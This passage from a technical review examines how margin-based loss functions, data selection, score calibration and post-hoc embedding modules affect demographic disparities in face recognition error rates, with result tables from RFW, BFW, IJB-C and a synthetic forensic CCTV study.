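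| Globalface, CosFace | Manual | 3.37 → 3.85 | 5.32 → 4.27 | 6.50 → 6.57 | 7.83 → 5.24 | 2.33 → 1.70 |
| Globalface, ArcFace | RL-RBN | 2.63 → 2.92 | 4.32 → 4.37 | 5.45 → 4.43 | 6.13 → 5.13 | 2.33 → 1.76 |
| Globalface, ArcFace | Manual | 2.63 → 2.97 | 4.32 → 4.42 | 5.45 → 5.60 | 6.13 → 4.82 | 2.33 → 1.89 |
| Balancedface, softmax | RL-RBN | 5.82 → 5.70 | 7.18 → 5.87 | 8.77 → 6.13 | 8.58 → 5.55 | 1.51 → 1.10 |
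| Balancedface, CosFace | RL-RBN | 4.88 → 4.53 | 6.07 → 4.85 | 7.02 → 5.48 | 7.07 → 4.73 | 1.45 → 1.21 |
| Balancedface, ArcFace | RL-RBN | 3.82 → 3.73 | 5.33 → 5.32 | 6.28 → 5.18 | 6.02 → 5.00 | 1.65 → 1.42 |

With ArcFace on Globalface, RL-RBN raised accuracy on African faces from 93.87% to 94.87% and lowered accuracy on Caucasian faces from 97.37% to 97.08%. Each group has 6,000 test pairs, so this means 60 fewer errors for African faces and 17 more for Caucasian faces. The drop for Caucasian faces is small enough to be due to chance, while the gain for African faces is about 2.4 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent.

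The trade-off between groups was larger with softmax on Globalface. Caucasian accuracy fell from 95.62% to 94.53%, or 65 more errors, while the other three groups together had about 630 fewer. But plain ArcFace, which uses the same margin for everyone, was more accurate for three of the four groups and almost as accurate for Africans. An operator who chose the softmax model, with a ratio of 1.20, over ArcFace, with 2.33, would gain very little for Africans and double the errors for Caucasians.

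On Balancedface, by contrast, no group did worse under RL-RBN. This was also nearly true in four smaller experiments with 12,000 training identities and normalised softmax as the baseline. Accuracy on African faces rose by 4.6 to 6.0 percentage points, and accuracy on Caucasian faces never fell by more than 0.3 points. So group-specific margins don't have to reduce accuracy much, if at all, for the group that starts with the highest accuracy.

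It is less clear that the gains come from treating groups differently. RL-RBN lets margins rise to 0.6, while the ArcFace baseline uses 0.3 for every group, so the average margin is also higher. A model with a uniform margin of 0.4 or 0.5 would separate the effect of larger margins from the effect of varying them by group, but Wang and Deng's comparison doesn't include one.

### Why group size is a poor guide

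The manual rule follows a common intuition that a group's error rate is high because the training set has too few of its faces. With CosFace and ArcFace, the rule lowered the error rate for Africans more than RL-RBN did. But it raised the error rate for Asians with all three losses, slightly with CosFace and ArcFace and by 0.8 percentage points with softmax.

Globalface has many more Asian faces than Indian or African ones, so the rule gave Asians the smallest margin of the three. But Asians had the highest error rate under softmax and ArcFace even on Balancedface, where every group has the same number of people. Their nearest lookalikes were also closer than those of any other group. A rule based only on group size could not account for this, whereas RL-RBN measured the separation directly and gave Asians larger margins.

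*Meta Balanced Network for Fair Face Recognition* (Wang, Zhang and Deng, 2022) replaces RL-RBN's agent with a direct calculation of how to adjust the margins. At each step, the method makes a trial update of the network using the current margins, then measures the differences between groups on a small, balanced set of extra images. Because the trial update depends on the margins, the method can calculate how a slight change in each margin would have altered those differences. It adjusts the margins accordingly before making the real update. To measure the differences, it compares each image with the least similar image of the same person and the most similar image of someone else. These hard cases are closer to the ones that cause errors than the averages in RL-RBN's reward are. The paper reports more balanced performance than with RL-RBN.

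### Which adjustments survive long training

A group-specific margin changes the scores that enter the softmax. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, studied which changes of this kind still matter late in training. Large networks often reach a point where they classify every training image correctly, and developers then continue training to push the loss closer to zero. For two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, and a raw score f, their loss for one example is

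loss = ω · log(1 + e^(ι − Δ·y·f))

Here ω is a weight on the example, ι is an additive adjustment and Δ is a multiplicative one. Each can differ by class or group.

They prove that for a linear classifier on fixed features that can separate the training data, only Δ affects the final decision boundary. Once every example is on the correct side, training reduces the loss further by making all the scores larger. Adding an ι of 2 matters when y·f is 3 but hardly matters when it is 300. Δ multiplies the score, so its relative effect stays the same as the scores grow. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) similarly shows that with additive adjustments alone, gradient descent, the usual training method, leads to the ordinary maximum-margin boundary, the same one it would reach without any adjustments.

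Giving a minority a larger final margin through a multiplicative adjustment requires a smaller Δ, which weakens the influence of its examples early in training. Kini and colleagues therefore combine multiplicative and additive adjustments. They tested the combination on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images. Accuracy in the worst subgroup was 68.1% with no adjustment, 70.1% with an additive one, 75.4% with a multiplicative one and 76.7% with both. The standard deviations were between 2 and 3 points, so the additive adjustment made no clear difference.

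Group-specific CosFace margins keep their effect after training error reaches zero, however long training lasts. Although CosFace's margin is additive, the theorem does not apply to it, because the proof requires scores that can grow without limit and normalisation prevents that. With a scale of 60, no score can exceed 60, while a margin of 0.2 always subtracts 12.

The theorem also concerns a closed set, in which test images belong to the same classes as the training images, so moving the boundary between two classes directly changes the errors. A face recognition system discards its boundaries after training and compares people who were not in the training set, so an adjustment helps only if it changes the embeddings. Kini and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes fixed features and is "still far from deep-net practice". *On the Implicit Geometry of Cross-Entropy Parameterizations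 for Label-Imbalanced Data* (Behnia, Kini and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis to learned embeddings, using a simplified model of a deep network. It shows that well-tuned adjustments can arrange the classes symmetrically however unbalanced the data are. This is closer to what a face recognition developer wants, but the result still applies to the people in the training set, not to new people.

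### Margins without group labels

RL-RBN needs a group label for every person in the training set. Xu and colleagues object that accurate labels are usually unavailable, and that there are too many possible groups to list. Their loss instead treats each image as a group of its own. At each training step, they compare images with all the wrong class centres and set a threshold that one in 10,000 of these comparisons exceeds. With the 28,000 identities in Balancedface, an average image has about three wrong centres above the threshold. If γᵢ is the share for image i and γ is the overall share, the loss is

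loss = −log( e^(s(cos θ − m)) / ( e^(s(cos θ − m)) + Σ e^(s(cos θⱼ + α·γᵢ/γ)) ) )

where α sets the strength of the penalty and the sum runs over the wrong identities. The version they tested also gives closer lookalikes more weight. Adding the same amount to every wrong score is equivalent to subtracting it from the right one, so this is CosFace with a margin of m + α·γᵢ/γ. People with many lookalikes get a larger margin, whatever group they belong to.

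With a 50-layer network trained on Balancedface, this loss had lower RFW error rates than ArcFace in every group. The rate fell from 3.32% to 2.92% for Caucasians, from 4.53% to 3.23% for Indians, from 5.05% to 4.25% for Asians and from 4.45% to 3.53% for Africans. The ratio of the Asian rate to the Caucasian rate fell only slightly, from 1.52 to 1.46. With a 100-layer network trained on Globalface, error rates again fell in every group, but by 22% for Caucasians and only 10% for Asians, so the ratio rose from 2.13 to 2.46. Part of the difference between the two losses may come from the base loss, since the penalty was added to CosFace rather than ArcFace.

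Xu and colleagues targeted false matches under a shared threshold, which RFW accuracy doesn't measure. They tested their method on Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW), which has eight groups defined by gender and ethnicity. At an overall FMR of 1 in 100,000, their measure of how widely group rates vary was 1.18 for their method and 2.49 for RL-RBN with ArcFace. They don't give the figure for plain ArcFace, so the result shows an advantage over RL-RBN but not how much either method improves on a uniform margin.

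KappaFace also sets margins person by person, but it looks at how loosely someone's images cluster instead of how many lookalikes they have. It estimates each person's concentration κ from the length r of their average embedding:

κ = r(d − r²) / (1 − r²)

where d is the number of dimensions. With d = 512, a person whose average embedding has length 0.8 gets a κ of about 1,140, and one with length 0.7 gets about 700. The loss then uses the term cos(θ + ψ·m₀), where m₀ is a base margin and ψ is a multiplier between 0 and 1. In the main experiments, 70% of ψ depends on concentration and 30% on the number of images. A person of average concentration gets a multiplier of about 0.65 with very few images and 0.35 with as many as anyone in the training set.

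After training on 85,742 identities, KappaFace had an FNMR of 3.4% at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 on IJB-C, a large collection of photographs and video frames, compared with 4.4% for ArcFace. The nine test sets cover general accuracy and changes of pose and age, but none of the results are broken down by demographic group. The method also may not help the group with the closest lookalikes. Wang and Deng found that Asian clusters in RFW were no looser than Caucasian ones, so a margin based on looseness would give Asians little extra margin.

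### Choosing people and pairs

Both remaining methods keep a uniform margin and change what the loss is applied to. In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) keep the loss unchanged but select the training data differently. They argue that a label such as "Asian" hides large differences in how typical its members are. To replace such labels with a continuous score, they added a classification layer to an existing face recognition model and trained it on Balancedface's four labels. A person's score is the average probability that this classifier gives to their labelled group.

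Their simplest selection rule repeatedly removes the lowest-scoring person from the group with the lowest average score. A second rule adds up the scores of a person's images instead of averaging them, which favours people with many images. They trained 34-layer networks on the resulting sets with ElasticArcFace, a variant of ArcFace that draws each margin at random around 0.5. The table gives RFW error rates in percent.

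| Selection from Balancedface | People | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 28,000 | 3.33 | 5.12 | 5.78 | 6.62 | 1.99 |
| Random removal | 24,500 | 3.72 | 5.53 | 6.45 | 6.85 | 1.84 |
| Summed scores | 24,500 | 3.82 | 5.27 | 5.68 | 6.02 | 1.58 |
| Random removal | 14,000 | 6.18 | 7.90 | 8.92 | 10.00 | 1.62 |
| Average scores | 14,000 | 7.99 | 8.17 | 7.80 | 9.05 | 1.16 |

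Removing 3,500 people by summed score lowered the African error rate and barely changed the average across groups. But the score mattered more for some groups than for others. When the researchers removed half of the African identities, accuracy for Africans was 92.8% if they kept the highest-scoring half and 90.0% if they kept the lowest-scoring half. In the same test with Asian identities, accuracy was 93.0% either way.

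Linghu and colleagues do change the loss. In August 2026 they proposed DeSCon, which adds a second term to ArcFace. ArcFace compares each embedding with class centres. The extra term compares embeddings with each other, as a deployed system does. For an image a and another image p of the same person, it is

loss = −log( e^(s·cos(a, p)) / Σ e^(s·cos(a, x)) )

averaged over all such images p in the training batch. The sum covers a's mated images and a selection of images of other people. In the variant called DeSCon-Hard, these are the ten most similar images of other people from the same demographic group. They are the pairs most likely to cause false matches, so the term acts on the extreme end of the score distribution, where operators set their thresholds.

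Linghu and colleagues tested this against their own versions of earlier methods, using one threshold for all groups. RamFace, like RL-RBN, sets a margin for each ethnic group. MixFairFace mixes the features of different people during training and needs no group labels. The table shows the Gini coefficient of false match rates (lower is more equal).

| Training set and layers | Test set | ArcFace | RamFace | MixFairFace | DeSCon-Hard |
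|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancedface, 50 | RFW | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Balancedface, 100 | RFW | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Balancedface, 50 | BFW | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Balancedface, 100 | BFW | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Balancedface, 50 | VGGFace2 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Balancedface, 100 | VGGFace2 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Globalface, 50 | RFW | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
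| Globalface, 50 | BFW | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

RamFace's group-specific margins made false matches more equal in four of the eight comparisons and less equal in the other four. This is the most direct evidence on whether such margins help under a shared threshold, and it gives little support for a reliable benefit. Both Globalface comparisons were among the four that improved, so the margins may be more useful when the training data are unbalanced. The test is limited because Linghu and colleagues had to rebuild RamFace from its description, without published code, and didn't test RL-RBN.

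DeSCon-Hard had a lower coefficient than ArcFace in all eight comparisons, for both false matches and false non-matches. Some differences are tiny. The drop from 0.64 to 0.58 on RFW could come from a single pair, so the consistency across test sets is stronger evidence than any one figure.

Linghu and colleagues leave out the error rates of individual groups because the coefficient already summarises the differences. They set each threshold to give a fixed overall FMR, so on a balanced test set a more equal distribution means fewer false matches for some groups and more for others, but the coefficient doesn't show which groups these are.

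### Labels, lost accuracy and unlisted groups

Any method that treats groups differently depends on whoever assigned the group labels. Wang, Zhang and Deng call race labels unstable and describe race as a social construct, so they sort faces by estimated skin tone instead. However, their four-tone test set is RFW renamed. In their eight-tone version, accuracy doesn't fall steadily as skin gets darker. ArcFace scored 92.3% on the lightest tone, 83.1% on the fourth, 88.4% on the sixth and 83.2% on the darkest. Much of this variation must come from something other than skin tone, and the pattern would make sense if each of RFW's four groups had been split into two bins.

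Neto and colleagues' continuous scores also depend on the original categories, because they trained their classifier on the labels they criticise. They acknowledge that a high score means only that an image is easy to assign to one of the dataset's groups. DeSCon needs ethnicity labels during training, but not when the trained model is used. Linghu and colleagues suggest that estimated labels could extend it to larger training sets, but using them would bring back the problem of unreliable labels.

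Another objection is levelling down, which means making groups more equal by serving some of them worse without helping anyone. Xu and colleagues raise this against RL-RBN, writing that its CosFace version performs worse on Caucasians than plain CosFace when trained on Balancedface. But Caucasian accuracy rose with that training set, from 95.12% to 95.47%. It did fall with Globalface, from 96.63% to 96.03%, although the other groups gained.

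Neto and colleagues' smallest training set, chosen by average score, produced the most equal error rates in their table, but every group did worse than with the full set. They propose judging fairness and accuracy together, and preferring models that no other model beats on both. For example, MixFairFace with a 50-layer network made false non-matches on RFW more equal, but it matched only 73% of mated pairs on IJB-C at an FMR of 1 in 100,000, compared with 91% for ArcFace.

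Finally, a method can only balance the groups that someone has listed. Wang and Deng write that RL-RBN could also handle gender and age, but they tested only the four ethnic groups. Combining attributes quickly multiplies the groups, and each one needs enough people for its distances to be measured reliably. Xu and colleagues instead work with individual images, and their BFW result suggests that this can help with gender and ethnicity together. Selecting people by continuous score may harm groups that the dataset never listed, because it removes the people who fit the four categories least well, and these may include the people most similar to those groups. RFW uses the same four categories, so it would not reveal any such harm.

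## Margins that depend on image quality

MagFace and AdaFace, two later margin losses, give each image its own margin, using the length of its embedding before normalisation as a sign of how clear the image is. Unlike RL-RBN, they don't need group labels.

ArcFace discards an embedding's length, although clear images tend to produce longer embeddings than blurred ones. *AdaFace* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2022) compared embedding lengths with scores from BRISQUE, a program that rates image distortion, on 1,534 training images. The correlation was 0.52, so length accounts for about a quarter of the variation in rated quality.

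### MagFace

Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *MagFace*, replace ArcFace's fixed margin with one that grows with the length a, and add a second term that rewards long embeddings:

loss = −log( e^(s·cos(θ + m(a))) / ( e^(s·cos(θ + m(a))) + Σ e^(s·cos θⱼ) ) ) + λ·g(a)

In their best setting for a 50-layer network, the two functions are

m(a) = 0.4 + 0.004·(a − 10)

g(a) = 1/a + a/110²

with λ = 35 and lengths between 10 and 110. Over that range g falls as a grows, so a longer embedding lowers the second term but brings a larger margin. For an image close to its own class centre, the larger margin costs little and training lengthens the embedding. For an image far from its centre the cost is high, and the embedding stays short. Meng and colleagues prove that each image has a single best length, which grows as the image moves closer to its own centre and away from the others. Length in MagFace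 therefore measures how easily the network recognises an image, which is related to sharpness but not the same thing.

On IJB-C, images with feature lengths of about 15 showed no face or a very noisy one. Those with lengths near 28 were mostly profile views, and those near 35 were clear frontal faces. Because most lengths fall in a narrow band, the training margins stayed close to ArcFace's 0.5 radians, ranging only from 0.46 to 0.53 (26 to 30 degrees). Hard and noisy images got the smaller margins and so had less influence. Widening the range to 0.35 to 0.61 radians made the model slightly less accurate than ArcFace, which Meng and colleagues attribute to giving hard images too little weight.

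### AdaFace

AdaFace first converts the length into a quality score q, which is 0.33 times the number of standard deviations by which the length differs from the recent average, cut off at −1 and 1. The term for the correct identity is then

cos(θ − m·q) − m·(q + 1)

with m = 0.4. At q = −1 this is ArcFace's term, and at q = 0 it is CosFace's. At q = 1 the angular margin turns negative and the subtracted margin doubles.

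The formula also changes how strongly an image influences the network. Kim and colleagues' gradient analysis shows that an image the layer still classifies wrongly has a weight of sin(θ − m·q) / sin θ relative to CosFace. The table shows this weight for images at three distances from their own centre.

| Quality score | Weight at 50° | Weight at 90° | Weight at 110° |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = −1, very short embedding | 1.25 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
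| q = 0, average length | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| q = 1, very long embedding | 0.59 | 0.92 | 1.06 |

The network cannot match an image to the right person when it lies 110 degrees from that person's centre. If the image is blurred, it may contain nothing recognisable, and the network could lower its loss only by learning irrelevant details such as clothing colour. AdaFace therefore gives it less weight than an equally hard but clear image. Among easier images, AdaFace gives blurred ones more weight than clear ones, about twice as much at 50 degrees.

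On surveillance video from the IJB-S test set, AdaFace ranked the right person first in 65.3% of searches against good-quality photographs, compared with 57.4% for ArcFace trained on the same collection. With a newer training set, the gap narrowed, with AdaFace at 70.4% and ArcFace at 69.3%. Part of AdaFace's advantage depends on Kim and colleagues randomly cropping, blurring and recolouring some of the training images. Without these changes, a 50-layer AdaFace model scored 40.95% on low-quality images, and CurricularFace, a margin loss that emphasises hard images late in training, scored 41.00%. With them, AdaFace rose to 41.82% and CurricularFace fell slightly.

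Length is also an incomplete guide to how useful an image is for recognition. In *FunFace*, Babnik, Boutros and colleagues (2026) compared AdaFace's lengths with scores from three programs that estimate this usefulness directly. Among poor images, length rose with estimated usefulness, but among better images it fell as estimated usefulness rose. The FunFace loss combines length with a second signal, an image's similarity to its own centre divided by its similarity to the nearest wrong centre.

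### How a quality margin could shift errors

Suppose the training photographs of one group were more often taken in poor light or from low-resolution video. Their embeddings would be shorter on average, so MagFace would give them smaller margins. Training would then push people in that group apart less strongly, so images of different people in the group might keep higher similarity scores and be falsely matched more often. AdaFace would reduce the weight of the group's hardest images. That would help if the images were unrecognisable, but if they were dark and still recognisable, the network would learn less from some of its most useful examples.

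MagFace could have this effect even if everyone's photographs were equally good. A group that the network recognises poorly would get shorter embeddings and therefore smaller margins, whereas RL-RBN raises the margin for such groups. The difference would probably be small. If one group's embeddings were 2 units shorter on average, its margin would be 0.008 radians smaller, while RL-RBN changes margins in steps of 0.1.

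This is a hypothesis about training, and neither Meng and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues report lengths or errors by demographic group. Some evidence supports its premises. Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, found that Balancedface has equal numbers of people from each group but is not balanced for brightness, head pose or image quality. *Assessing Bias in Face Image Quality Assessment* (2022) found that one class of quality estimators worked best for White faces and worst for Black or Asian ones, so a quality signal may be less reliable for some groups.

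### MagFace and AdaFace compared with ArcFace by group

Wu and Bowyer also tested released models on the less clear half of a set they had balanced for quality, pose and brightness. Two models, one trained with ArcFace and one with MagFace, share a 100-layer design and the MS1MV2 training set. A third used ArcFace with a larger training set, Glint360K. The table gives FNMRs in percent, using the same threshold for everybody, set at an overall FMR of 1 in 100,000.

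| Group | ArcFace, MS1MV2 | MagFace, MS1MV2 | ArcFace, Glint360K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 18.4 | 18.4 | 10.0 |
| Asian men | 6.9 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| White women | 9.9 | 10.6 | 4.2 |
| White men | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Black women | 8.4 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Black men | 5.9 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| Indian women | 5.4 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Indian men | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.8 |

Replacing ArcFace with MagFace changed no group's error rate by more than 1.5 percentage points. The error ratio fell from 6.4 to 5.4, but only because MagFace rejected five more of the 900 mated pairs of White men. Changing the training data nearly halved the error rate for Asian women and narrowed the error gap from 15.6 to 8.8 percentage points, but raised the ratio to 8.2.

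*LabellessFace* (2024) trained models with ArcFace and MagFace on Balancedface and found a larger difference between the two losses on RFW. Compared with ArcFace, MagFace lowered the error figure for Caucasians from 0.115 to 0.099 but raised it for Asians from 0.185 to 0.203. The ratio of the worst-served group's error to the best-served group's rose from 1.73 to 2.06. A smaller margin for people with close lookalikes would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between the losses, such as MagFace's reward for long embeddings.

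*Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026) compared a released AdaFace model with an ArcFace model. The gap between demographic groups in the share of mated pairs matched was 10.2 percentage points for AdaFace and 9.9 for ArcFace, with standard deviations of about 3 points.

### Blurred and noisy test images

Poor images may also harm some groups more when a finished model is in use. Wang and Deng trained two 50-layer networks on Balancedface, one with softmax and one with ArcFace, and tested them on copies of RFW degraded by blur filters of ten sizes or random noise at ten strengths. As the images got worse, accuracy fell for both Caucasian and African faces, and the gap between them widened. They conclude that poor image quality harms recognition more for people with darker skin.

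The accuracy gap would also widen if both groups' error rates rose in proportion, so a widening gap is weaker evidence than it seems. Wang and Deng plot accuracies for this test but do not report error ratios. Neither network used a quality-dependent margin, so the test does not show whether one would help.

Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) tested ArcFace, MagFace and AdaFace in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*. They searched a gallery of MORPH photographs with blurred or shrunken probes and counted an error when the closest face belonged to the wrong person. Blur left similarity scores between different people almost unchanged but lowered scores between photographs of the same person, so the wrong person sometimes ranked first. With ArcFace and probes of 28 by 28 pixels, this happened in more than 10% of searches for women.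 The pattern was the same for all three losses, even though MagFace and AdaFace take account of image quality in training. The difference between women and men was much larger than the one between African-American and Caucasian people, whereas Wang and Deng emphasized race.

In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) degraded synthetic faces and searched for them with an ArcFace model. False negatives rose as the images got worse, while false positives peaked near the original quality. Lowering the threshold to recover missed matches would increase false positives again, so group differences on poor images depend on how the operator sets the threshold.

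### Eight recognisers on synthetic CCTV

*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) reports a much larger test. Courts want to know how well a method works for a particular suspect, but almost no real CCTV collections include many people from each group. Geradts, who works at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, therefore used image generators to create 4,991 synthetic people, balanced over 18 ancestry groups, gender and age.

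Each person had passport photos and appeared in everyday scenes. Geradts kept a clean copy of every scene and made two CCTV stills from it with added noise and compression, one with faces about 64 pixels wide and the other with faces about 32 pixels wide. There were also simulated videos from six types of camera. Every non-mated pair showed two different people of the same ancestry and gender. Each type of image had its own threshold, set to give an overall FMR of 1 in 1,000.

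The groups hardly differed on passport photos. On CCTV stills and video, false matches were two to three times as common as average for Afro-Caribbean, South Asian and Southeast Asian faces, and almost absent for European ones. The ranking of the groups was similar across systems, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.88 on video. With the one commercial system, Indonesian faces in video had 2.5 times the average FMR (95% interval 1.4 to 3.7).

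Forensic laboratories increasingly report a likelihood ratio rather than a match. A ratio of 1,000 means that the system's score for two images is 1,000 times more probable if they show the same person than if they show different people. Geradts compared a single conversion from scores to likelihood ratios, fitted for everybody, with separate ones fitted for each group. Relative to the average group, the shared conversion gave ratios that were too high by a factor of about 2 for Indonesian faces and too low by a factor of about 2.6 for Northern European faces. The spread between these extremes was more than fivefold, or about 0.75 on a base-10 logarithmic scale.

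The next table lists the eight systems with the overall error in their likelihood ratios, which is 0 for perfect ratios and 1 for uninformative ones. ViT-B is a transformer network, unlike the other systems whose design is known.

| System | Training set | Video | CCTV stills | Clean scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace, ViT-B with KP-RPE | WebFace12M | 0.362 | 0.115 | 0.090 |
| AdaFace, ViT-B | WebFace4M | 0.406 | 0.144 | 0.125 |
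| AdaFace, 101 layers | WebFace12M | 0.423 | 0.161 | 0.144 |
| AdaFace, 50 layers | MS1MV2 | 0.500 | 0.204 | 0.197 |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | not given | 0.410 | 0.135 | 0.114 |
| ArcFace, 101 layers | WebFace4M | 0.435 | 0.166 | 0.141 |
| ArcFace type, 100 layers | Glint360K | 0.438 | 0.156 | 0.131 |
| Commercial system | undisclosed | 0.347 | 0.127 | 0.115 |

The newest recogniser, AdaFace with KP-RPE, was the most accurate on clean scenes and stills but had the largest spread on video, at 0.81. This is evidence that better accuracy need not bring smaller group differences. It is only weak evidence that this model is less fair than the others, because the average spread was close behind at 0.75.

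The table can't isolate the effect of AdaFace's margin, because no two of these models differ only in their loss. The 101-layer ArcFace and AdaFace models were trained on different datasets, and the ArcFace and AdaFace models trained on WebFace4M use different networks. Geradts also used the 50-layer ArcFace model to remove lookalikes from the synthetic set, which makes that model's results too favourable. The agreement on ranking suggests that AdaFace's margin does not reorder the groups, but the margin could still enlarge or shrink the differences between them.

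### What correcting for quality changed

Unequal image quality does not appear to cause most of the differences between groups, because they largely remain after an analysis accounts for it. Geradts fitted a statistical model of non-mated scores that included image quality, gender, age and features such as glasses. Adjusting for all of these together reduced the effect of ancestry only from 0.42 to 0.35 standard deviations. Including image quality when converting scores to likelihood ratios cut AdaFace's error on video from 0.44 to 0.26 but left the spread between groups unchanged.

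Geradts degraded every group's test photographs in the same way, so the experiment shows that equally poor images can produce unequal errors. It does not show whether one group's training photographs were worse, or whether a quality-dependent margin caused any such difference to affect the errors.

An evaluation can also lose its poor images before any comparison. With its default settings, the commercial system found no face in 22% of the images, mostly small faces from CCTV and video. Lowering the minimum distance between the eyes cut this to 3.3%.

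### How much came from the image generator

Generated people were more alike in some groups than in others. With one generator, Geradts had to discard 70% of West African candidates as near-duplicates, compared with 26% of Northern European ones. Groups whose members looked more alike had higher false match rates (correlation 0.71). When Geradts regenerated 1,008 of the people with a different generator, the spread fell from 0.70–0.94 to 0.37–0.48. The second generator's ranking of groups also agreed less well with real faces.

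Geradts therefore repeated the tests on photographs of real people from BFW and RFW. The table gives averages over six recognisers at original image quality. A shift of +0.30 means the shared conversion makes a group's likelihood ratios about twice as high as they should be, relative to the average group.

| Group | FMR relative to average, BFW | Shift, BFW | FMR relative to average, RFW | Shift, RFW |
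|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 1.70 | +0.38 | 1.14 | +0.12 |
| Asian | 1.41 | +0.16 | 1.07 | −0.12 |
| Black or African | 0.72 | 0.00 | 1.63 | +0.10 |
| White or Caucasian | 0.17 | −0.54 | 0.13 | −0.11 |

Results on both sets confirm that White faces get far fewer false matches than average and Indian faces get more. Geradts concludes that the direction of the bias comes from the recognisers and its size depends on the images. Support is mixed for Black faces, whose FMR was below average on BFW. On FairFace, a third set of real photographs, the commercial system's FMR for Black faces was at the median, while Indian faces had 2.5 times the median rate and White faces 0.3 times.

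Results on real faces are also evidence against the idea that poor image quality creates the differences between groups. On ordinary FairFace photographs, the highest group FMR was already 2.8 to 3.6 times the lowest across the seven open recognisers. Degrading the images to CCTV quality raised this range only to 3.2–3.9 times.

### Correcting scores without group labels

Geradts tried to reduce the differences by cohort normalisation, which adjusts scores after the comparison and leaves the model alone. The method compares a probe with 600 other faces of mixed origin and rescales its score:

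normalised score = (score − mean of cohort scores) / standard deviation of cohort scores

A face that resembles many others has a high cohort mean, so subtracting that mean partly offsets its high similarity scores with strangers. A second version uses only the 100 most similar cohort faces.

On synthetic video, the top-100 version halved the spread in likelihood ratios, from 0.75 to 0.37. The highest group FMR had been 33 times the lowest and was now 12 times as high, while the FNMR dropped from 53% to 30%. With FairFace photographs at CCTV quality, the same version reduced the FMR ratio from between 3.2 and 3.9 to between 1.8 and 2.3. It did not narrow the difference between women and men on synthetic faces, and it slightly widened that difference on BFW.

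The top-100 version failed on SCface, which has real surveillance images of 130 mostly Croatian people. After Geradts applied a likelihood-ratio conversion fitted to synthetic stills, 4% to 7% of non-mated pairs got a ratio above 1, which wrongly favours a match. With the whole cohort, only 0.5% did, and the conversion worked almost as well as one fitted to SCface itself. Geradts chose this combination after comparing several, so it needs confirmation on other CCTV images. SCface is too small and too uniform to show whether the combination also makes errors more equal between groups.

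## Reshaping the embedding space after training

Retraining a model to even out its errors is expensive, and an operator who bought a finished model usually can't retrain it. Conti and colleagues instead add a small network, the "Ethical Module", to a finished ArcFace model. They come from Télécom Paris and Idemia, which supplies face recognition to police forces.

ArcFace stays frozen. The module passes ArcFace's 512-number embedding through a layer of 1,024 units and outputs a new 512-number embedding, which the system compares as before. Conti and colleagues trained the module on the same 5.1 million images of 93,000 people used to train ArcFace. Computing the embeddings took four hours on one graphics card, and each training run took eight. The module needs no labels once trained. For training, a private classifier supplied the gender labels, and the researchers excluded anyone if fewer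 than 75% of their images got the same label.

The training loss has no margin. It is the von Mises-Fisher version of normalised softmax, with one concentration for all women and another for all men:

loss = −log( C(κ)·e^(κ·cos θ) / ( C(κ)·e^(κ·cos θ) + Σ C(κⱼ)·e^(κⱼ·cos θⱼ) ) )

Here κ belongs to the gender of the person in the image, and κⱼ to the gender of each wrong identity.

### What a group's concentration changes

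Training pulls an embedding towards its own class centre and pushes it away from the others. Differentiating the loss gives the strength of each force:

pull towards the right centre = κ·(1 − p)

push from wrong centre j = κⱼ·pⱼ

where p and pⱼ are the probabilities that the loss assigns to those identities. The concentration multiplies each force, but it also changes the probabilities, and that effect is usually larger.

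The pull on an image toward its own centre falls to a tenth of its full strength when the probability of the right identity reaches 90%. If all 93,000 people have the same concentration and the image lies at right angles to every wrong centre, this happens 57 degrees from its own centre at κ = 25, 47 degrees at κ = 20 and 25 degrees at κ = 15. So a lower concentration setting, despite its name, makes training draw a person's images closer together, which should reduce false non-matches.

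A higher κ directs far more of the push at lookalikes, who cause most false matches. At κ = 15, a wrong centre 65 degrees away gets about 570 times the probability of one 90 degrees away. At κ = 25, the ratio is about 39,000.

Each group's concentration, κ, also affects the other group. In 512 dimensions, C(κ) shrinks roughly as e^(−κ²/1024). If κ is 45 for men and 30 for women, an image at the same angle from a man's centre and a woman's centre is given a higher probability of being the man whenever that angle is below about 86 degrees. Changing men's κ therefore changes the forces on women's images, and Conti and colleagues consider the best pair of values difficult to predict.

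They tried 81 pairs on IJB-C. The table shows the results with women's concentration fixed at 20. For the two ratios, the threshold is set so that the sex with more false matches has an FMR of 1 in 1,000. The last column uses an overall FMR of 1 in 1,000.

| Men's concentration | Women's FMR / men's | Women's FNMR / men's | Overall FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 2.57 | 3.73% |
| 15 | 1.15 | 1.98 | 2.90% |
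| 20 | 2.34 | 1.82 | 2.74% |
| 25 | 5.58 | 1.59 | 2.76% |
| 30 | 4.97 | 1.63 | 2.83% |
| 40 | 2.69 | 1.77 | 2.89% |
| 50 | 1.02 | 1.97 | 3.02% |
| Unmodified ArcFace | 2.04 | 1.79 | 2.68% |

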